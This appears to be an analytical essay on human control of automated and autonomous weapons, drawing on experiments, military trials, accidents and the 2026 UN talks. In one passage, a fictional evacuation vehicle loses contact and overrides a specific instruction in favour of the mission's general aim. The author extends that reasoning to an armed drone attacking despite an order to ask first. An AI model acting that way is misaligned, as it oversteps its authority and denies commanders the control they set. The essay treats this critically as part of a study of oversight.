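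That result is a problem for weapons, because uncertainty is what an operator most needs to know about a doubtful target. The way the uncertainty was presented may explain the result, since a few words such as "no IFF reply for 40 seconds" are easier to use than a set of probabilities. *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2015) reports an earlier experiment in which greater transparency did not improve operators' awareness, although they judged better how far to trust the robot.

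A display can also show the raw data the machine uses. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021), a talk at NASA, described experiments on 48 people with experience of air traffic control. An aid recommended manoeuvres to keep aircraft apart. After several rounds of perfect advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would bring two aircraft too close together. Controllers normally see traffic from above, with no picture of height, so half the participants also had a display showing the aircraft from the side.

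The extra display improved routine performance slightly and greatly reduced the harm done by the aid's first failure. The experiments were closer to a Patriot crew's situation than most laboratory work is, because the participants knew the job and the aid failed without warning after a run of successes. They also add some evidence on whether experienced people perform worse when their aid fails, a question the nuclear control room study left open. They didn't include a failure of simpler automation for comparison, so they can't show that more automation makes the failure worse.

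The profile display helped because, like a second sensor, it gave participants a way to check the advice. For a Patriot crew, an equivalent display might show a track's height over the past minute, its distance from the nearest safe corridor, and the time of the last successful IFF test.

### Plays, and automation that adapts

A *play* is a prearranged plan for people and machines that an operator can start with one command, such as "search this building". Plays make machines easier to direct, because the operator doesn't have to specify every movement, and easier to predict, because everyone has practised the same plan. The commanders who supervised about 100 robots at Fort Campbell used plays.

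In 2005, Raja Parasuraman, Scott Galster and colleagues tested plays in RoboFlag, a computer game of capture the flag in which one person supervised up to eight simulated robots against an equal number of opponents. Participants could call plays, steer robots by setting points for them to reach, or do both. They completed more missions successfully, and in less time, when they could do both than when they had only one method. Being able to abandon a play when the opponent does something unexpected therefore seems as valuable as the play itself. This is harder with a real swarm, because someone first has to notice that the plan no longer fits.

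*Adaptive automation* changes how much the machine does according to the situation or the operator's state. In principle, it keeps people practised and involved during quiet periods and helps them when they are overloaded. A 2009 experiment by Parasuraman, Keryl Cosenzo and Ewart de Visser compared three arrangements in a simulated reconnaissance mission. Participants identified targets from a drone, planned a route for a ground vehicle, answered radio messages and watched a map for changes. They had either no help, constant help from software that recognised targets, or the same help only when they began to miss too many changes on the map.

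Both adaptive and constant help raised awareness and lowered workload. Adaptive help lowered workload more than constant help did and was better for spotting changes, but it showed no clear advantage for awareness.

In a weapon, however, this arrangement hands target recognition to software when the operator is least able to check it. If the operator is overloaded because the tracks are confusing, the software may also have trouble with them. The operator also has to keep track of another mode change, one that nobody commanded. An adaptive system could instead take over routine work, such as radio reports, so that the operator has more time for identification. Johnson and colleagues say the main difficulty with such systems is choosing what to adjust and when.

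### What the National Academies found, and the evidence since

In 2021 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed this field for the Air Force in *Human-AI Teaming*. The committee, led by Mica Endsley, expected AI to need people for the foreseeable future and warned that people would supervise it badly without displays and training designed for the purpose. The committee considered it useful to think of people and AI as a team, even though machines are not people's equals, and wanted humans to remain in charge. Much of the review proposes further research, with dozens of objectives on awareness, transparency, trust, training and measuring a team's performance.

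*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which covered more than 100 studies and tested whether combining people and AI improves decisions. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was fairly small, at about 0.23 standard deviations.

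Suppose a person identifies 70% of aircraft correctly, an algorithm 80%, and the two together 76%. The pair does better than the person alone but worse than the algorithm alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found losses of this kind where the AI was better than people, and gains where people were better than the AI. They also found losses on decision-making tasks and gains on creative tasks. Wilson and colleagues point out that a better model may therefore lead to a worse result from the pair.

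This is evidence against the assumption that adding a person always makes a weapon safer, but it doesn't show that people should be removed from the decision. Few of the studies involved a task like an engagement, and most scored responses against a known correct answer. Average accuracy also counts all errors equally, but a person who lowers it slightly may still prevent the rare error that destroys an airliner. Designers should find out which cases people judge better than the machine and direct operators' attention to those cases. In air defence, they are probably the cases in which the crew has information that the computer lacks.

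### Military trials in 2025

The US Air Force has tested AI-generated plans in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an air operation, worked on simulated problems with and without software from several companies. After the second experiment, the Air Force reported that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

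That is about 300 solutions per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read them all, so in practice the software also has to choose which ones the officer sees. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said in September 2025 that the machine had produced plans much faster, but that not all of them were workable.

After the third experiment, the Air Force reported that 97% of the best program's solutions were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those from people, who took about 19 minutes. The gap in quality is striking, but the result compares software with people rather than different ways for them to work together. To measure coordination, the Air Force would have to report how often officers spotted the 3% of bad plans, whether they could say what the software had left out, and how they coped when it failed. A crew that approved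 every plan would have scored well in this experiment, and would continue to do so until conditions changed.

Flight tests have shown that a fighter pilot can direct uncrewed aircraft, an arrangement often known as the "loyal wingman". In the summer of 2025, the pilot of an F-16 and the crew of an F-15E each directed two XQ-58A Valkyrie drones during air combat training in Florida. That October, an F-22 pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to command an MQ-20 Avenger over Nevada. These flights demonstrated the simplest form of directability, in which a drone receives commands and carries them out. The public announcements didn't include figures for the pilots' workload or for how often a drone did something its pilot didn't expect. Either figure would be better evidence of whether one person can fight in one aircraft while supervising others.

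In August 2025, Reuters reported on two accidents during US Navy tests of drone boats off California. In one, a software fault stalled a drone boat, and while officials were trying to fix it, another drone boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. In the other, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the support boat's captain into the sea. Rescuers pulled the captain out. Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software.

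Both accidents are consistent with failures to meet the three requirements. In one, the moving boat either did not detect the stalled boat or did not react to it in time. In the other, the boat under tow should not have been able to respond to its engine controls. Software from two suppliers also had to coordinate before any person was involved. The boat tests exposed lost coordination, but a failure rate cannot be calculated from them because the number of hours the boats had run without trouble is not public. The DASH experiments measured output but did not observe coordination closely.

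### The argument over the word "teammate"

Critics think that the language of teams is itself harmful. A human teammate shares the danger, can be ashamed of a mistake and can refuse an order. People who hear a machine described in the same way may expect similar loyalty or common sense from it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), which favours close cooperation with machines, gives the example of an autonomous supply vehicle that keeps following a platoon's sergeant. The soldiers conclude that it has become attached to the sergeant, but a quirk in its training makes it favour familiar data when it chooses which radio beacon to follow. Soldiers who believed in the attachment might expect the vehicle to protect the sergeant under fire.

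The second complaint is about responsibility. If a team made the decision, each person can blame another member, including the machine, which can't be punished. Government experts who discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations have agreed that policy should not treat such weapons as if they were human. Puscas notes that this position is hard to reconcile with research on human-AI teams.

Defenders reply that the crew and the machine depend on each other whatever the machine is called. Patriot's computer relied on someone to enter the corridors, and the crew had to know what the computer would do with "unknown". Calling the system a tool may have made this dependence easier to overlook, since a tool like a hammer has no intentions to display. The founders of the approach don't think machines are like people, either. Klein and colleagues wrote that no automation then existing or on the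 horizon could fully enter the kind of compact that people have. They expected that, at best, it might one day take part as a young child or a novice does, taking language literally and having little sense of what matters.

The defenders are right about design, and the critics have a point about training and public language. It is less clear how much calling a machine a teammate changes behaviour. Participants in the simulated drone campaign run by Holbrook and colleagues deferred almost as often to a plain text box as to a talking humanoid, which suggests that people can trust a machine too much without thinking of it as a person. Researchers could test the effect of the word by giving two groups of soldiers the same system, calling it a teammate to one group and equipment to the other, and counting the errors each group caught. Until then, designers can adopt the three requirements without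 describing the machine to crews as a teammate.

### Operators as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes working animals as a better model. Like the sniffer dog's handler, soldiers who take an assault dog into combat can often sense when it is about to misbehave. They also answer for what it does after they let it off the leash. Wood would treat people who use opaque AI systems as handlers instead of users.

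The most practical part of Wood's proposal is to have handlers present while developers train the system, so they know what data it learned from and what mistakes it made. Wood also wants them to try to trick and break it, accompany it on operations, and afterwards help technicians work out what went wrong. A handler who had watched a model mistake tractors for tanks would have reason to hesitate when it identified a tank in a field. Handlers also learn during training which of the system's answers were right, whereas people reviewing real targets may never find out.

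Wood acknowledges limits to the comparison with dogs. A flaw in one model may affect every weapon that runs it, whereas a dog's mistake harms the people near it. The warning signs also differ, because dogs fail from fear or excitement and software fails from bad data, programming errors or enemy interference. Soldiers may also grow too fond of their machines. Wood recalls a report of a bomb disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot. One suggested remedy is to pair a handler with a program instead of a particular vehicle, so that the handler can sacrifice the vehicle and keep the program.

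A larger difficulty with that remedy is that developers may replace a model overnight, while a dog remains the same animal from one week to the next. The new version may have lost some of the old faults and gained others, and a handler's feel for the old one could then be worse than none, because the handler would trust it. The handler would need time with each new version before using it, which an army in a hurry to fix its software might not allow. Numbers are also a problem, because a dog usually works with one handler, while many autonomous weapons are meant to let one person direct several.

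This model makes responsibility clearer, but it may place too much of it on the handler. It is fair to blame a handler for releasing a weapon in conditions where it is known to fail, but much less fair if the fault was in the training data and nobody had told the handler. Wood's claim that handlers should answer for outcomes therefore depends on armed forces providing the access to training that he recommends. The proposal has not yet been tested in a trial. The nearest evidence is the comparison between West Point cadets and the public, in which people who could do the task themselves were harder to mislead.

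### Command through bounded orders

Another approach is to direct machines the way officers direct one another. Devitt's *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer speak for themselves. Before deployment, a commander would set out what an autonomous system may do in various foreseeable situations. In the example of the drone and the truck, the instruction to break off if permission does not arrive within 15 seconds would be a simple directive of this kind.

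Hepworth and colleagues extend the idea using *mission command*, a doctrine in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. They argue against constant control partly on practical grounds. An enemy can jam the link it depends on, and waiting for a person loses the speed that armed forces want from autonomy. They admit that the doctrine only partly applies to machines. Machines can meet its requirements for competence and accepting risk, but can only partly meet those for shared understanding, following a commander's intent and disciplined initiative. Mutual trust doesn't apply, because a commander can have confidence in a machine but the machine can't trust the commander.

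In a fictional example of the model, a ground vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to stay concealed, and to report with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey. Dust slows the vehicle, adding 2–3%, and it carries on within its authority. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7%, and the vehicle's request for guidance doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway because the overall aim is to save the soldier's life, and the commander approves the decision afterwards.

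For a medical evacuation, this is probably the right behaviour, because waiting beside a tree could kill the patient. Hepworth and colleagues present it as the kind of initiative a good human subordinate would show. But as soon as the vehicle lost contact, it went beyond what it had authority to do alone by putting the commander's general purpose ahead of a specific instruction. An armed drone that reasoned the same way might lose its link, infer that its commander mainly wanted the radar destroyed, and attack despite an order to ask first if civilians were near. Weapons need some limits that no interpretation of the mission can relax, and they need a different safe response to a lost link than an ambulance does.

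Even the 5% limit is ambiguous. If the delay from the dust counts, the vehicle was already halfway to its limit before it reached the tree. If only detours count, it could have lost far more time on the original route without having to report it. A human subordinate would probably understand what the commander was worried about. A machine applies whichever interpretation its programmers chose, so the commander needs to know which one they chose.

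Annett and Giordano propose a model with firmer checks. It would adjust a system's autonomy to the mission, require human approval at set points as a situation escalates, and keep a log that others can audit. They want more human involvement when the risk is high and more autonomy when time is short. Missile defence often combines high risk with little time, as when the Tornado approached the Patriot battery in Kuwait, and the model doesn't specify which should take priority.

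Orders given in advance work best if the commander can foresee the situations that matter and state a limit the weapon can measure, such as a boundary, a time or a type of target. A weapon can follow "do not fire beyond this line", but it can follow "avoid harming civilians" only if it can recognise civilians reliably. Except for simple boundaries, choosing good limits requires the knowledge of a weapon's failures that Wood wants handlers to gain during training. An army that adopted bounded orders would therefore still need people with that knowledge to help write them.

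## What rules on human control require of the operator

Teaching people a weapon's faults takes time and money, and armed forces are more likely to spend both if a rule requires it. Rules and proposals on human control use four main phrases, which differ in how much the operator must know and be able to do.

*Positive human control*, a phrase from US air defence, means roughly that a weapon fires only when a person has decided that it should. Patriot's Weapon Safe feature enforces this by preventing a launch until an operator consents. The operator can prevent any launch, but the rule doesn't require them to have any particular knowledge, and an operator who consents to every launch still complies with it.

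*Appropriate levels of human judgment* is the Pentagon's standard for autonomy in weapons. It allows the judgement to come well before the launch.

Campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) prefer the phrase *meaningful human control*. They generally mean that people need enough information, understanding and time to make a real decision, and the power to carry it out. This is the most demanding of the four standards, but no treaty defines it.

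*Context-appropriate human judgement and control* is a compromise from the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. It lets the knowledge and power required of operators vary with the situation, so a crew defending a ship at sea might need less of both than a crew attacking targets in a town.

### The Pentagon's directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It is internal policy, which the Pentagon can change without asking Congress. The 2023 text requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A commander who chooses when and where to switch on an automatic mode may have exercised enough judgment, even if nobody approves the launches that follow.

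The directive is more specific about equipment, requiring an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators", gives "feedback on system status" and provides clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions". The armed services have to test weapons under realistic conditions and train operators in what the weapons can do. An autonomous weapon has to complete its attacks within a time and area that fit its commander's intentions. If it can't, it has to stop or prompt the operator for further instructions.

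A service could meet these sensible requirements and still leave its crews poorly prepared. A screen clearly marked "automatic" gives feedback on status, but it might not have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown. The directive also sets no minimum length of training, so American Patriot officers and their Israeli counterparts, who train for much longer, could both count as "trained operators".

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some weapons that operators supervise, including those that defend crewed bases and vehicles against fast or saturation attacks. These defensive weapons are the ones most like the Patriot missile system in automatic mode.

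### The draft and the agreed text in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and has 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so a few states can block a proposal that most support. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on elements of a possible agreement about lethal autonomous weapons.

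GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, lists what context-appropriate control could involve. It says states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. They should ensure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable itself, and that it can't significantly change its own mission without human intervention. The draft also calls for realistic testing, training, understandable interfaces and measures against automation bias. It uses "should" for most of these measures, and "must" mainly where it restates existing law.

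In the final week of talks, in September 2026, the wording changed to "control and human judgment". Because "human" now clearly describes only the judgment, a boundary that shuts a weapon down when the weapon crosses it could count as control, as long as a person judged where to put the boundary. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the debate, records Israel welcoming the change because the old phrase suggested continuous control over the weapon. Greece preferred the original but accepted the new version on the understanding that humans would exercise the control.

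The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it, and the final version omits earlier references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those properties affect whether an operator can know when a weapon will fail and whether anyone can later reconstruct what happened. These terms weren't in the December draft either, so negotiators apparently added them in 2026 and then removed them.

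The report also defines, for now, which weapons the talks cover. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the agreed description, which covers weapons and components that operate together and are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without intervention by a human operator. The group's chair stressed the word "capable", according to another United Nations transcript. On that reading, the description covers a Patriot battery even in semi-automatic mode, because the crew could switch it to automatic.

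The chair also distinguished a category of targets from a specific group. A weapon programmed to find and attack radar trucks fits the description because it selects which trucks to attack. A weapon sent against a formation that its crew has already identified appears to fall outside it.

Networks of weapons and sensors make it harder to define where a weapon begins and ends. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, which suggested parts that a weapon needs to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, since the battery can fire without it. As EJIL: Talk! points out, "operating together" is looser, and in a network the sensor that finds a target may change from one engagement to the next. The combination that counts as the weapon may therefore change too. An inspector would first have to establish which interface to examine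 and which operator's training to review.

### The Review Conference and the states' positions

The experts' report has no legal force of its own. It went to the convention's Review Conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to work out an instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether it should be binding.

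This was weaker than a proposal from October. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a plan by Peru's ambassador for 15 days of treaty negotiations in each of the two years, leading to a draft protocol in 2028. A group of seven countries had wanted 25 days and a draft in 2027.

The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. At a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its own form. China supported developing rules within the convention and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. Britain welcomed the experts' report and wanted to preserve the consensus behind it. Austria was disappointed that a few delegations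 had made major last-minute changes, but wanted to use the text as the basis for treaty negotiations. Seven countries were pressing for a binding protocol: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

Türkiye joined the consensus on the report but opposed using it as a step towards a binding treaty. It stated for the record that the phrase "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control. In its view, the word "must" in the text refers only to obligations a state already has.

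Counts of support for a treaty differ because they measure different things. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of starting negotiations, 70 of them members of the convention. By November, the campaign Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. In October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, but a vote for a resolution commits a government to much less than a treaty does. None of this support was enough under the consensus rule.

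For now, an operator's obligations come from existing international humanitarian law, which governs how wars may be fought, and from national rules such as the Pentagon's directive.

### Testing the standards on known failures

The table applies three of the standards to five ways of losing coordination. It uses the UN draft of December 2025 for its detailed measures, although the September report has since superseded that draft. Meaningful human control would address all five if it required adequate information, understanding and time, but without an agreed definition an inspector could not check compliance.

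| Failure and test case | Positive human control | Directive 3000.09 | UN draft, December 2025 | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode confusion: F/A-18, 2003 | Addressed, if each launch needs consent | Partly, through status displays and training | Partly, through interfaces and training | Whether the weapon can launch without consent and whether the screen shows the mode |
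| Lost shared reference: *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* | Not addressed, since people chose to fire | Barely, though a status display might reveal an IFF fault | Barely, through interfaces and training | Equipment faults and track records, but not which aircraft a speaker had in mind |
| Lost awareness: no clear shootdown | Not addressed | Partly, through training | Partly, through measures against automation bias | Length of watches and results of surprise drills |
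| Lack of comprehension: Tornado, whose crew had little training on false alarms | Not addressed | Largely, through testing and training | Largely, through testing and training | Test records and crews' knowledge, but not faults that no test revealed |
| Lack of time: Tornado, whose crew had about a minute | Not addressed, and approval may delay a necessary launch | Partly, through limits on time and area | Partly, through limits on area, duration and number of attacks | Time available in an engagement, compared with the time crews take in drills |

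The favourable result in the first row depends on Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, in which nobody ordered a launch. If the command centre ordered one, as The Washington Post reported, it had already consented.

The rules mostly concern one weapon and its operators, so their largest gap is shared reference between units. The crew of *Vincennes* received a track number from another ship, and the crew of *Gettysburg* needed to hear from the carrier which jets were still flying. Even with a clear interface and a trained crew on each ship, the crews could have failed to share what they knew. To test for this, an inspector would have to watch several units exercise together and change a track number or switch off a data link without warning them.

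Even where a check is possible, the rules rarely set a pass mark. An inspector could time how long a crew takes to stop a launch, but neither the directive nor the draft states how much spare time is enough. An armed service could test for automation bias by planting wrong labels in an exercise and counting how many its operators catch, but the draft calls only for "measures" and sets no target.

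The rules also have no outside inspector. The Pentagon reviews its own weapons, and the UN draft relies on each state to conduct legal reviews and investigate incidents internally. An outsider could see that a Patriot battery has two modes but would need its logs to find out which one the crew used. Without a traceability requirement, a state that accepted the September text might not have to keep logs that show this.

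### Human approval without control

Critics of human-in-the-loop rules argue that a person can satisfy them without controlling anything. An inspector can confirm that the operator gave the required approval, but the record looks the same whether the operator examined the target or pressed the button out of habit. Either way, the state can report full compliance and blame the operator when something goes wrong.

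The shootdowns give this argument some support. People decided to fire at Iran Air Flight 655, the Tornado and the jets near *Gettysburg*, so a rule that only required human approval would have permitted all three attacks. The reprimand that an Army board recommended after the F/A-18 shootdown shows that blame can fall on a person who had only seconds to act. At the UN talks, Panama argued that states need human control partly so that courts can determine who is responsible for a violation. That is a reasonable aim, but holding a person responsible doesn't give that person the means to prevent the violation.

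The three cases show that approval isn't sufficient, but they can't show that it is useless. They are on record because the weapons hit or nearly hit the wrong aircraft, whereas an operator who refuses to fire at a friendly jet may leave nothing to investigate.

The reply, similar to Kahn's, is that people can exercise control earlier, through design, testing, limits on area and duration, and the chain of command. States that disagree about a treaty largely agree on this. Israel told the UN group that people can exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate. The ICRC, which wants binding rules, said that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in each attack. Singapore gave the practical reason that a person probably couldn't intervene meaningfully against threats that arrive within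 seconds.

A simple formula shows how much such limits could help an air defence battery in automatic mode:

*expected mistaken engagements = friendly aircraft passing per hour × hours in automatic mode × chance of mistaking each one*

Suppose 20 friendly aircraft pass every hour and the computer mistakes one in 1,000 for a missile. Over 24 hours in automatic mode, the battery can expect 0.48 mistaken engagements, or about one every two days. If commanders allow automatic mode only during the two hours when they expect an attack, the figure falls to 0.04. If they also reroute most of the aircraft, so that five pass each hour, it falls to 0.01. Both measures reduce mistaken engagements without improving the computer's identification or giving the operator more time.

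These limits help most with a lack of time, because people make the important decisions before the attack begins. They also help with a lack of comprehension, as long as the weapon's mistakes don't cluster in the hours and places where commanders allow it to operate. In the example, the chance of a mistake stays at one in 1,000, but a jet with a failed IFF unit might face a much higher risk.

The limits also have to be compulsory. The ICRC called the proposed measures a minimum and said all were necessary, even if the details varied. Canada thought states should choose among them according to circumstances rather than be obliged to adopt them all. Bangladesh warned that loose wording would make safeguards optional. The September report also removed references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch, although the reply treats design as one of the main points of human control.

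The reply is only partly convincing on mode confusion. Designers can add a consent step, but every limit on area, time or type of target is a setting that someone can misremember. The standby order that preceded the F/A-18 shootdown was the kind of control through command recommended in the reply.

Limits set in advance do even less to address the loss of shared reference. Commanders can protect a friendly jet with a no-fire zone only if they know where it will fly and everyone is referring to the same jet. Plans can also change during an operation, as they did on the night *Gettysburg* fired, and somebody then has to tell every crew.

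Lost awareness causes a similar problem. An operator who doesn't have to approve each launch can follow individual tracks less closely, but someone still has to notice when the situation no longer fits the limits. A Patriot crew in Iraq that had stopped paying attention to friendly aircraft overhead would have had little reason to ask for different settings.
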